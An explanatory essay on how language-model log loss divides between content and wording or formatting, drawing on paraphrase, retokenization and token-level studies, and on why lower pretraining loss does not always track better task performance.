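# Log loss and task performance: how much of a language model's capacity goes to wording and formatting

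## What next-token training rewards and why it is accused of waste

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. Developers pretrain it on a very large collection of text, much of it from the web, adjusting it to give more probability to whatever actually follows. They track progress with log loss, which falls as those probabilities rise. Log loss treats wording and formatting the same way as content, so failing to predict a synonym, comma or line break raises it just as failing to predict a date or a step in a proof does. Researchers disagree about whether this wastes much of the model's capacity, and their disagreement is hard to follow without the arithmetic behind log loss.

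### Tokens and log loss

A model predicts text in units called tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or white space, depending on the program that splits the text. Raschka's online explainer *next token prediction* shows how text provides its own training examples. The targets are the same sequence of tokens shifted by one place, so the model learns to predict each token from all the tokens before it. Five tokens give four predictions, and nobody has to label the data.

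For each prediction, the model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The log loss, also called cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over all the tokens. In Raschka's examples, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.693 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.605. These losses use natural logarithms, so they are in nats. Logarithms to base 2 give bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the same two losses are 1 bit and 6.64 bits.

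This example assumes that the sentence "The Danube flows into the Black Sea." is split into eight tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. The first token has no context before it, so the model predicts only the other seven. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Token | Probability given to it | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Danube | 1/1024 | 10.00 |
| flows | 1/16 | 4.00 |
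| into | 1/4 | 2.00 |
| the | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| Black | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Sea | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| . | 1/2 | 1.00 |

The losses add up to about 17.24 bits, an average of 2.46 bits (1.71 nats) per token. More than half of the total falls on "Danube", because nothing before it indicates that the sentence is about a river, let alone which one. Geography has a small effect on the loss. A model that had never learned where the Danube ends might give "Black" a probability of only 0.1, which would raise the average to 2.92 bits. If the writer had instead chosen "runs" over "flows", and the model gave "runs" a probability of 1/64 with the other probabilities unchanged, the average would rise from 2.46 to 2.75 bits, even though the sentence would state the same facts.

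Many papers instead report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss in nats. Here it is about 5.5, as if the model were choosing among five or six equally likely tokens each time. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* works through the calculation for GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, and gets 19.44.

The bits also measure the length of the text in an ideal code. A token with probability 1/16 needs four bits, so the same model could be used to store the rest of the Danube sentence in a little over 17 bits. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) relies on this equivalence between lowering next-token loss and shortening the code for the text.

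The phrase "next token" makes the objective sound narrower than it is. The model reuses its computation on each token when it predicts later ones, and training adjusts all of that computation together. The LessWrong forum post *next token prediction is a misleading term* explains that the computation at "Danube" therefore has to help predict both "flows", the next token, and "Black", four tokens later.

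### Entropy and KL divergence

No model can bring log loss down to zero, because most texts could have gone on in several ways. After "The food was", to borrow an example from *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020), a writer might put "delicious", "expensive" or "bland". Let p(w) be the true probability that a writer continues with the word w, and q(w) the probability that the model gives it. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, set out the standard identity:

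expected log loss = entropy of the text + KL divergence of the model from it

Σ p(w) log 1/q(w) = Σ p(w) log 1/p(w) + Σ p(w) log p(w)/q(w)

The second line follows from writing 1/q as 1/p times p/q, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Entropy is the average loss of a perfect predictor, one that gives every continuation its true probability. It depends only on the text, so it is also called irreducible loss. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the extra loss that arises because the model's probabilities differ from the true ones. It is never negative, it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree, and a better model could remove it.

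Suppose that at a given point in a text, half of all writers would use "flows" and the other half "runs". A model that gives each word probability 0.5 has an expected loss of one bit, all of it entropy. A model that gives "flows" 0.8 and "runs" 0.2 has an expected loss of 1.32 bits, and the extra 0.32 bits are KL divergence. A model therefore minimizes its expected loss by matching how often people choose each word.

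Arora and Goyal take a contrasting case from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". Any human reader knows that "they" means the councilmen, so the entropy of the answer is zero. A model split evenly between councilmen and demonstrators has a loss of one bit, all of it KL divergence. One bit of loss can therefore come from a harmless toss-up between synonyms or from a failure to understand. Arora and Goyal conclude that telling the two apart requires asking people what else could have come next, because the model's loss on a text is not enough on its own.

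Researchers estimate the floor by extrapolation. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) puts it at 0.593 bits per byte of text in one set of measurements, where the best model tested, Kimi-K2-Base from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached 0.638. On that estimate, about 93% of the model's loss is entropy. The estimate is uncertain because it comes from a curve fitted to the losses of published models. The paper's checks allow a floor as high as 0.638, which would mean that Kimi-K2-Base has already reached it.

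The division between entropy and KL divergence does not match the division between wording and knowledge. Most of the ten bits at "Danube" in the Danube sentence are entropy, yet they concern what the sentence is about. If a model misjudges how often people write "runs", the resulting KL divergence is purely a matter of style.

### Capacity, base models and post-training

Capacity is how much a model of a given size can store and compute. Storage depends on the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has many billions of them. Computation depends on the layers, the processing stages that each token passes through in order, because each layer can use only the results of earlier ones. For example, to give the birthplace of someone's mother in one pass, a model has to identify the mother before it can retrieve her birthplace, so it needs enough layers left for the second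 step.

A model can gain one kind of capacity without gaining the other. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, compare small transformers (the standard design for language models) on questions of this type. One passes each token twice through the same four layers. Another has eight separate layers, so it does the same computation per token but has nearly twice the parameters, 6.6 million against 3.4 million. The eight-layer model needs a second copy of every fact because its second lookup happens in different layers from the first, which offsets some of the gain from the extra storage.

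A base model, which has only been through pretraining, continues text. As Raschka notes, the pretraining objective gives it no direct label for whether a statement is true or an answer helpful. Developers then use post-training to turn it into an assistant or improve it at particular tasks. Post-training includes more next-token prediction on example conversations, where developers often count the loss only on the assistant's replies. It also includes reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that people or automatic checks have scored well. A check on the final answer to a sum does not depend on how the model phrased the working. The machine-learning researcher Beren, in an essay of August 2026, describes reinforcement learning as now the larger part of what developers do. The complaint about waste therefore applies mainly to base models and to whatever an assistant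 inherits from one.

### Three claims of waste

*Conceptizer* (Zheng and Shani, 2026) illustrates the complaint with a passage that reads "practice the following sun", where the next word is "safety". A base model gave "safety" and "protection" a probability of 32% each. Training on this passage raises the probability of "safety" and lowers that of "protection" as if it were a mistake.

People draw at least three conclusions from cases like this and tend to treat them as one: that surface detail (synonyms, spelling, punctuation, layout, voice) accounts for most of the loss, that it uses up the model's capacity, and that it adds noise to the training signal. Any one of these could be true while the others are false.

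The claim about the loss figure concerns only what the loss counts, and it may well be true without being a problem. If writers of some language tossed a coin between two spellings at every tenth word, each toss would add one bit to every model's loss, no matter how long the model trained. But a model needs almost no capacity to assign each spelling a probability of one half. The tosses would raise the loss without changing which of two models had the lower loss.

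Log loss can understate how much of a model's capacity goes to wording. A model that has memorised a common software licence predicts each token of it with near certainty, so the licence adds almost nothing to the loss, even though its exact wording is still stored in the parameters. *VL-JEPA* (Chen, Shukor and colleagues, 2025), a Meta paper co-written by Yann LeCun, criticises training on exact tokens for models that answer questions about images and video. If such a model is asked what will happen when someone flips a light switch down, "the lamp is turned off" and "room will go dark" are both right, though they share no words. Training on exact tokens makes the model learn word choice, style and paraphrase as well as the answer, which Chen and colleagues call "unnecessary computing effort". Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, has also called this kind of training wasteful.

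Beren makes a milder criticism, comparing a model's capacity to the aperture of a telescope. Common, coarse features appear first, and a larger aperture resolves finer ones. A model trained on raw web text therefore learns forum styles and celebrity gossip well before any serious mathematics, and needs a lot of capacity to reach the mathematics. Gossip is content, so this criticism is as much about which texts to train on as about wording. Beren thinks highly of the objective itself, because a model cannot lower the loss without predicting better.

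Models do devote some machinery to layout. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes research at Anthropic into how its model Claude predicts line breaks. The researchers found that Claude tracks its place in the line along helical curves in a six-dimensional space. This mechanism is elaborate for such a simple task, but the finding doesn't show how much of the model such mechanisms occupy, or whether anything more useful would have taken their place.

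The claim about noise concerns individual training steps. After each token, training adjusts the scores that the model converts into probabilities. The gradient, which sets the size and direction of the adjustment, is the model's probabilities minus a list with a one at the token that appeared and zeros everywhere else. In the sun-safety passage, this pushes the score of "safety" up in proportion to 0.68 and the score of "protection" down in proportion to 0.32. A later passage where the writer chose "protection" pushes the two scores in the opposite directions. Over many passages, the model's probabilities settle at the true frequencies, so the objective does not, on average, treat "protection" as an error.

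Individual training steps still vary around their average. Zhang and Chen isolate this variation as the difference between the token frequencies in the training text and the one token that appeared. The difference averages to zero, but its size does not depend on the model, so it persists even after the model has fitted the text. It disappears only where the context allows a single next token.

Zhang and Chen also tested whether the scatter harms learning. Their models learned facts in a small artificial language and then had to combine pairs of facts in ways that training had not covered. A model trained only on the final answers ended at 99% accuracy, averaged over six runs. The same design trained on every token rose to 78% and then fell to 49%. When they replaced each sampled token with the full set of frequencies, which removed the scatter, the model ended at 73%. The scatter therefore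 accounted for part of the damage, and something else about having to predict those tokens accounted for the rest. The result comes from tiny models and a language with one sentence template, and the unpredictable tokens determined which fact came next rather than which synonym was used.

Noise and limited capacity also have different remedies. A developer can average out noise by using more text for each update, without adding parameters. A strict, intricate citation style produces no noise once the model has learned it, but it still takes up capacity.

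These claims have led to two opposed positions. One, held by Chen and colleagues, is that the objective wastes capacity on detail that has no bearing on whether an answer is right. The other, which the essayist Gwern sets out in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, is that once a model has learned the detail, only understanding can lower the loss further, so the objective eventually forces the model to understand. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nostalgebraist (nost, 2021) agrees that this is true of a perfect predictor but doubts that any feasible reduction in loss gets close enough to perfect prediction to matter.

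## How much of the loss is wording and layout

A writer decides what to convey and how to put it, and a model pays for both decisions in bits. The chain rule of probability separates the two costs. Let x be a text and m its meaning. If x can have only one meaning in its context, the probability of x is the probability that the writer wants to convey m, times the probability that the writer then words m as x. Taking negative logarithms gives

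−log p(x) = −log p(m) − log p(x | m)

The first term on the right is the loss from the content, and the second is the loss from the wording, which here includes layout. They add up to the total loss on the text.

### Free choices and habits

Suppose a sentence answers a question with two possible answers, and each answer has eight possible wordings. A model with no information about the question or the writer gives each answer a probability of 1/2 and each wording of that answer a probability of 1/8. Its loss is 1 bit for the answer and 3 bits for the wording, so wording makes up three-quarters of the total.

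A model that works out the answer from the context saves 1 bit. Now suppose the writer uses one favourite wording half the time and the other seven equally often, so each of those appears one time in fourteen. The entropy of the wording is

½ × log₂ 2 + ½ × log₂ 14 ≈ 0.5 + 1.9 = 2.4 bits

A model that has learned this habit saves 0.6 bits. No model can save the other 2.4.

| What the model has learned | Content (bits) | Wording (bits) | Total (bits) |
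|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| The writer's habit | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| The answer | 0.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Both | 0.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Wording accounts for 75% of the loss at the start, but for only 0.6 of the 1.6 bits that a model can save, or about 37%. The other 2.4 bits of wording loss are irreducible because they come from random choices, such as which spelling to use. Only the learnable 0.6 bits take up capacity that could go to the answer. Once a model has learned everything it can, its remaining loss is all wording, so a large share of wording in the loss is not by itself a sign of wasted capacity.

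The reduction in loss from learning something also differs from the capacity needed to learn it. Predicting the answer to a problem might take a long calculation, while predicting a habit of wording or layout only requires learning how often it occurs.

Writers tend to make few free choices about layout and mostly follow habits. Suppose a writer is equally likely to mark the items of a 20-item list with hyphens or asterisks. The first mark adds one bit to a model's loss. The next nineteen add almost nothing if the model has learned that writers stick to one mark. A model that had not learned this would have a loss about 19 bits higher on the list.

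### Measuring the split with paraphrases

p(m) is the sum of the probabilities of all the wordings that mean m, but nobody can list every way of phrasing a sentence. Sivan and Tsodyks (2024), in *Information Theory of Meaningful Communication*, avoid the sum by using a paraphrase. They measure a model's loss on the original text, then measure it again with a paraphrase placed before the text and a note saying that the two tell the same story in different words. Since the paraphrase already supplies the content, the remaining loss is an estimate of the loss due to wording, and the difference between the two measurements is the loss due to content.

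The study used 20 true stories that the linguist William Labov had collected in interviews, many about times when the speaker had been in danger. GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases, and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct supplied the probabilities. In one story, a boy scout gets into trouble during a swimming race. Given only the story up to that point, the clause "And going down the third time I caught cramps" takes 38.3 bits to encode. Adding GPT-4's paraphrase, "On the third round, I was hit with cramps", to the context reduces this to 24.4 bits, which is the estimate for wording. The 13.9-bit difference is the estimate for content.

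Across all the stories, clauses averaged about 40 bits, roughly 20 for content and 20 for wording. That is about 0.9 bits per character, close to Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate of one bit, which he got by having a person guess the next letter. The content of individual clauses ranged from about zero to 100 bits, depending partly on the information already available to the model. Opening clauses had the most content on average, but this difference disappeared when the researchers included the interviewer's question.

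If the method works, clauses whose meaning people can guess in advance should have little content. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, guessed the meaning of 31 out of 535 sampled clauses from the story so far, and volunteers guessed 23 of those 31. Most of the 23 had an estimated content near zero, but three came out at 10 to 12 bits, so the estimate for a single clause can be far off. The averages changed little with a second set of paraphrases, a smaller Llama model, a base model or a Mistral model.

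The even split is rough and could be wrong in either direction. GPT-4 changed vocabulary more often than sentence structure, and its version of the cramps clause kept the words "third" and "cramps". Llama can copy whatever the paraphrase keeps, so some of the loss counted as content is really wording. Paraphrasing errors have the opposite effect. GPT-4 changed the swimming race to a running race, and the loss from correcting a mistake like that counts as wording, although the mistake is about content.

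GPT-4 also wrote more formally than the speakers. It changed the boy's "we was doing the 50-yard dash" to "We were participating in a 50-yard sprint". If a listener can learn something about the boy from his dialect, the paraphrase left out content. The wording share therefore depends on how much two texts may differ and still count as having the same meaning.

The 20 bits of wording also don't measure how much the model had to learn about wording. Labov's stories use 72 different characters. A model that treated them as equally likely would have a loss of about 6.2 bits per character, or nearly 280 bits for an average clause of 45 characters. Llama's loss is 40 bits per clause. Much of that 240-bit difference must come from spelling, grammar and common phrases, but the paraphrase method doesn't break it down.

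The 20 bits may include both free choices and habits that Llama has failed to learn. *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (2019) notes the same ambiguity in comparisons of loss across languages.

Labov's stories are transcribed speech, with no headings, lists or code, and the split between content and wording may differ in other kinds of text. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) used language models to divide texts into smaller and smaller units of meaning, from the main idea down to single words. For several collections of text, the entropy of the resulting trees was close to language models' loss on the text itself. Both were lower for children's stories than for fiction and poetry, which suggests that an average from one kind of text will not hold for all kinds. In *Information Theory of Random Composition Trees*,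 Sivan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) proved that in their model of such trees, entropy grows in proportion to the length of the text. The trees describe how a text divides but not which words it contains, so the match between entropy and loss does not separate content from wording.

### The same text in different tokens

Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, used the most extreme form of the paraphrase method, in which the prefix has exactly the same characters as the original but is divided into different tokens. For example, a model that normally reads "probable" as one token can also read it as "prob" followed by "able", if both are in its vocabulary. They divided each of 50 Wikipedia passages in 20 alternative ways, then put each version before the normal one, with a note that the two texts were identical.

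The loss of OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, fell from about 2.5 nats per token on the passages with no prefix to about 0.06 with one, a drop of nearly 98%. The prefix contained the wording as well as the content, so almost nothing was left to predict. This makes it less likely that the 20 bits of wording in Labov's stories come from a general failure to use the prefix. It doesn't rule that out, because recognising the same text is easier than recognising the same meaning in other words.

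The model still had to predict how the second copy would be split into tokens. Jain and colleagues estimate that this would contribute up to about 0.69 nats per token to the loss if every split were equally likely. The actual contribution was far smaller, probably because the model's training text was always split in one standard way.

*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how strongly a model expects words to be divided into tokens in the usual way. After "Hello", the small model OLMo2-1B gives "world" a probability of about 3%. If the prompt ends with "Hello wor", the model gives the missing "ld" a probability of only about 0.05%, even though the prompt contains more of the word, because in training it never saw "world" divided at that point. This expectation has nothing to do with meaning, and the model has learned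 it so well that it adds almost nothing to the loss on ordinary text.

Jain and colleagues also tested versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points during pretraining. The model's loss on text without a prefix levelled off, but its loss kept falling when the text followed a copy of itself divided into different tokens. The model was still getting better at recognising text in unfamiliar tokens, but its ordinary log loss hardly reflected the improvement.

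### Which tokens matter

Another way to break down the loss is by token. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark that measures log loss on 546 kinds of English text and code, adds up the loss for each entry in a model's vocabulary. In its example, which tests the 2023 model Pythia-7B on web text, 5% of the entries accounted for roughly half of the total loss. These were mostly common entries that were easier to predict than average, so they must have made up more than half of the text to contribute that much loss.

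Token frequency alone cannot separate wording from content. The common tokens behind this half of the loss include commas, articles and other short words, but also "not", which can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A comma may be hard to predict because the writer could either stop or add another fact. A rare token may only be an unusual synonym.

In *R2R*, Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025) instead checked what difference each token made. They compared two reasoning models from DeepSeek's R1 family, with 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. The larger model had written 7.6 million tokens in answer to questions. For each token, the researchers gave the smaller model the preceding text and checked whether it would choose the same next token.

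Where the two models' choices differed, the larger model completed the sentence from each choice. A third model, Qwen2.5-72B, then classified whether the two sentences differed in meaning, logic or conclusion. Replacing "Let's" with "Let us" changed none of these. In a problem about squaring 9999, the larger model wrote that the calculation was hard and put it in another form, while the smaller model started writing digits immediately. Qwen classified this as a change in the reasoning.

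| Type of question | Tokens where the models differ | Tokens where the difference changes the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Code | 10.3% | 4.7% |
| Question answering | 20.2% | 9.7% |
| All | 10.8% | 4.9% |

More than half of the disagreements were therefore harmless, but the others had large effects. On AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, the smaller model gave a different final answer from the larger one on 45% of the questions, and its accuracy was just over a fifth of the larger model's. Fu and colleagues then used the larger model only for tokens where the smaller one would have changed the reasoning. The combination solved 16 of the 17 problems from the 2024 competition that the larger model had solved on its own.

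These percentages are shares of tokens, not of the loss. Fu and colleagues also found that the smaller model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spread its probabilities, was on average 3.8 times as high at tokens that changed the reasoning as at other tokens. Combined with the 4.9% in the table, this implies that about a sixth of the smaller model's total entropy fell on those tokens. This link between entropy and changes in reasoning is one reason some researchers apply reinforcement learning only to high-entropy tokens.

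The share of differences that matter may be higher than 4.9%, because Qwen's comparison stopped at the end of each sentence. A choice that led to a mistake two paragraphs later would have counted as harmless. The results also come from text written by a model, and developers had trained the smaller model to imitate a larger one. People's writing probably contains more free variation in wording.

### Several wordings for one answer

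The probability a model spreads over different wordings can also distort a test of its knowledge. Researchers used to test GPT-2 and GPT-3 on multiple-choice questions by comparing the probability of each option as a continuation of the question. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, point out that other wordings of the right answer take probability away from the wording given as an option. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gave "U.S. of A." a lower one.

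The switch follows from the chain rule, because an option's score is the probability of the answer times the probability of that wording given the answer. Suppose a model gives the United States, the correct answer, a probability of 80% and Canada 10%. If the probability of the wording "U.S. of A." is only 1% when the answer is the United States, that option scores 0.8%. "Canada" scores nearly 10%, because almost everyone writes it the same way. Comparing the scores therefore selects Canada, even though the model gives the United States eight times the probability.

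Holtzman and colleagues correct for rare wording by dividing an option's probability after the question by its probability after a generic phrase such as "the answer is:". A rare wording has a low probability in both places, so much of the effect cancels out. For the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on the science questions in OpenBookQA and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 63.3%. The researchers suggest that the correct answers there are often stock phrases, which score better on raw probability.

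One experiment tested whether competing wordings caused the errors by reversing questions about causes and effects. Originally, the model compared two endings for "The bar closed because". In the reversed version, it read each possible cause first and scored the same ending, that the bar closed. This removed the competition in the example. "It was 3:30 AM" had been far less probable than "it was 3 AM" as an ending, but when either came first, the model gave the bar's closing about the same probability.

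The results for the full set of questions are less clear. After the reversal, accuracy based on raw probability rose for four of the eight models, stayed the same for one and fell for three. The largest model's accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. Reversing the questions also made some of them less natural, which could have hidden part of the benefit. The experiment therefore shows that the competition exists, but not that it caused most of the errors.

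*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition cannot change the model's choice if the total probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two options. In the example with Canada, about 89% of the probability lies outside the options and the gap is about 9 percentage points, so competition can change the result.

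When a model writes out its own answer, it mostly doesn't need to predict a particular wording, because any correct wording will do. Concept losses apply a similar idea during training by giving credit for several words with related meanings.

### The comparison with images

Research on images has already measured how much of a model's code describes detail that people cannot see. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) used a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, to compress small photographs. The model encoded each photograph from coarse to fine, and the researchers measured how far the picture was from the original as the code grew longer. The first bits removed most of the error, and more than half of the full code described imperceptible differences. The model generated high-quality images even though it needed longer codes than the best rival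 methods.

Later models shortened the codes. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) reports 2.37 bits for each colour value in a pixel, compared with 3.12 for a 2019 method on the same collection of photographs. Earlier models therefore used extra bits on some detail that a better model could predict. We can't tell from these totals whether that detail was visible.

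The comparison between images and text fails because text has no equivalent of fine visual detail. A small change to a pixel makes a small change to the picture, so a developer can discard the finest differences first. In text, changing one letter can reverse an instruction, as when "now" becomes "not", whereas GPT-4's paraphrases changed most of the words and usually kept the meaning. The importance of layout also depends on the text, since indentation is decoration in a poem but determines which commands belong to a loop in the programming language Python.

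A diffusion model can leave fine detail until last, but a language model has to choose its wording as it goes, and each choice becomes part of the context for the next. Much of the invisible detail in a photograph is also random camera noise, whereas spelling, grammar and layout follow rules that a language model has to use capacity to learn.

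## Why a lower loss does not always mean better task performance

To reach a low loss, a language model must assign accurate probabilities to all the ways a sentence might continue, including those a good writer would reject. Writing well takes only one good continuation, and people are much better at finding one than at estimating those probabilities.

### People against small models

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) paid 60 people to go through web text one token at a time and guess each token before a website revealed it. They made 18,530 guesses, with an average accuracy of 29%. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same text. GPT-Neo-125M, an open model with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, also beat every person. Practice hardly helped. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours,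 and still scored between 26% and 32%.

Training rewards accurate probabilities as well as a correct first guess, so a second experiment estimated people's perplexity. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, but people can compare tokens, and those comparisons are enough to calculate the probability they give the real next token. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, and a player thinks the real next token is twice as likely as one of the others and four times as likely as the other. The player's probability for the real token is then 1/(1 + 1/2 + 1/4), or 57%.

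Shlegeris and colleagues showed 54 people prompts with two candidate tokens, the real next token and one sampled from GPT-2-small's predictions, and asked how likely each was to be real. They weighted the answers to estimate people's loss over the whole vocabulary. After 1,640 comparisons, the estimated loss was higher for people than for GPT-2-small, a 117-million-parameter model that writes far less coherently than they do.

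Both experiments probably understate human ability. Players had to guess fragments of words as well as whole ones, and the gap between humans and models narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole words. That filter also removed many rare names, which models predict better than people do, so the fragments may not explain all of the narrowing. In the second game, players had to choose among eleven probabilities between 1% and 99%, under a scoring rule that some found hard to follow. Log loss heavily penalizes confident wrong answers, so a player who knew English well but estimated probabilities poorly would score badly.

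Readers who discussed the work online also objected to the comparison with Go programs, which are called "superhuman" because they beat champions who have trained for years, while nobody has trained that long at guessing tokens. One of the researchers later conceded that the first version had slightly overstated the results, particularly for GPT-2-small, but remained confident that people predict tokens less well than the smallest models in practical use.

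The other objection was that predicting single tokens is the wrong test, because people want models that write long, coherent passages, which humans still did better. Defenders replied that a passage's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so a model that predicts tokens better also predicts passages better. Writing a good passage is a separate task. The two sides disagreed mainly about which task to call language modelling. Neither denied that a model could have a lower loss than a person and still write worse.

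Shlegeris and colleagues explain the result partly by capacity. A model that imitates text has to devote capacity to every feature that helps it predict the next token, including features that don't affect whether a reader finds the text coherent. Predicting web text also takes very broad knowledge, perhaps more than a person can remember.

Reading times give some idea of what models know that readers don't. People read predictable words faster, so researchers can test how well a model's probabilities account for how long readers spend on each word. Until about 2022, models that predicted text better also accounted for reading times better. Among newer models, those that predict text better account for reading times worse. Oh and Linzen show both trends in a 2026 opinion article, *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, using two collections of reading times, one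 from keystrokes and one from eye tracking.

One proposed explanation for why models with lower loss can be worse at predicting reading times is that they remember more than readers do. Given "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a large model assigns a high probability to "Tupelo", while many readers never learned the answer or have forgotten it. Models also retain the preceding text better. When a passage repeats, they give the repeated words probabilities near one, but readers speed up much less than they would if they remembered the passage word for word.

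The evidence for these causes is partly correlational. One analysis found that models predicted proper names much better than readers did, and that the gap was wider for larger models. Models trained on less text matched readers more closely, but limiting the training text changes many things besides factual memory. Oh and Linzen's examples include both wording, such as the ends of idioms, and facts, such as Elvis's birthplace. Better-than-human prediction therefore doesn't measure wasted capacity, since some of it reflects knowledge a user might want.

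### Small differences in loss

A difference in loss that looks negligible can also separate a model that can do a task from one that can't. The pseudonymous writer janus argued this in response to nostalgebraist's doubts that feasible reductions in loss would matter. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single wrong step makes it fail. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, the task succeeds with probability p¹⁰⁰. If each step also has only one acceptable token, the loss on that step is −ln p.

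| Chance that a step is right | Loss per step (nats) | Chance that all 100 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6931 | practically zero |
| 90% | 0.1054 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 0.0101 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.0010 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.0001 | 99% |

Raising a model's per-step reliability from 50% to 90% lowers the loss by 0.59 nats per step, but the model still has almost no chance of completing the task. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% goes from usually failing to usually succeeding, even though its loss falls by only about 0.009 nats per step.

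Differences in style can easily obscure a saving of 0.009 nats. In the earlier example, a model that misjudged how often writers choose "flows" over "runs" had an extra expected loss of 0.32 bits, or 0.22 nats. Correcting that one misjudgement lowers the loss as much as raising the probability of each of about 25 steps from 99% to 99.9%.

Nostalgebraist replied that the argument applies only while a model's reliability is rising through the steep part of the table. Ordinary writing also takes many steps, yet its quality improves smoothly as models grow. This is partly because an odd word seldom ruins a text, and partly because even small models choose an acceptable next word nearly every time, so they are already past the steep part. Any task with enough steps where a mistake ruins the result must have a steep part somewhere, but you can't tell where from the average loss.

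The figures in the table also depend on errors being permanent. This was mostly true of GPT-3, which, as janus noted, continued from its own mistakes as if they were true. A model that can catch and correct its errors will do better than the table implies, and its success also depends on how well it corrects them, which the loss per step doesn't measure.

Task performance can change even when the model does not. When janus asked GPT-3 in plain English to sort lists of five whole numbers, it succeeded 28% of the time. Adding ten worked examples raised this to 50%. A prompt written like documentation for Python code raised it to 76% without any examples, although it contained no more information about how to sort. GPT-3 has a single average loss on a given set of test text, so its loss cannot explain why the three accuracies differ.

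### Equal loss, different ability

Two models can also have the same loss but differ in what they have learned. Liu, Xie and colleagues tried to produce such pairs in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022). They generated artificial text from known rules, and more realistic text from an existing language model, so they could calculate the entropy exactly. They then trained models until the loss was close to the entropy, so the models' predictions were nearly identical and nearly perfect. Most of these models filled in hidden words using the context on both sides, instead of predicting the next token.

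In one study, language models with nearly the same loss differed in their performance on other tasks. Accuracy kept rising when training continued after the loss had levelled off. Larger models did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss. Adding a training objective designed to damage later performance produced models with the same loss and lower accuracy.

A lower loss does not always mean better task performance because a task can draw on a model's internal representation of a text as well as its final probabilities, and many representations lead to the same probabilities. Liu and colleagues tested this by training a simple classifier on either the models' internal features or the true probabilities of the hidden words. The classifier did better with the internal features, even though a model that stored only the true probabilities would have the lowest possible loss.

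Among models with equal loss, those that did best on other tasks tended to be the "flattest", meaning that small changes to their parameters raised the loss least. Liu and colleagues proved that standard training favours flat solutions once the loss has reached its minimum. If that holds for real models, part of what a model learns in pretraining comes from the training procedure and is not reflected in the loss.

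The finding that a lower loss does not always mean better task performance may not carry over to models trained on real text. The experiments used simplified text because the researchers could not train a model on real text all the way down to its entropy. When loss is further above the entropy, it seems to be a better guide to task performance. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models pretrained on the same data to the same loss have matching capabilities, even if they differ in size, training settings, architecture or tokenizer.

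Many proposed ways to save capacity change the training text, by cleaning it, labelling it or rewriting it in one style. Log loss is least reliable for judging changes of this kind. For example, text rewritten in one style would be easier to predict whether or not the model had learned anything more from it.

### Forecasting scores from loss

To predict how well a large model will do before paying to train it, developers fit a curve, called a scaling law, to the results of small models and extend it to larger ones. Loss usually follows such curves closely. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data on whether loss predicts task scores. They found a close fit to a linear trend, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

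Averages over many tasks behave better. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models on three collections of web text and fitted the average error rate on 17 tasks with the formula

error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

where L is the loss and the other three constants come from the data. On this curve, equal reductions in loss remove more errors as the loss gets lower. The researchers fitted it to small models and forecast the results of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which took 20 times as much computation to train. The table gives the difference between the forecast and actual error rates, as a percentage of the actual rate.

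| Training text | ARC Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.94% |

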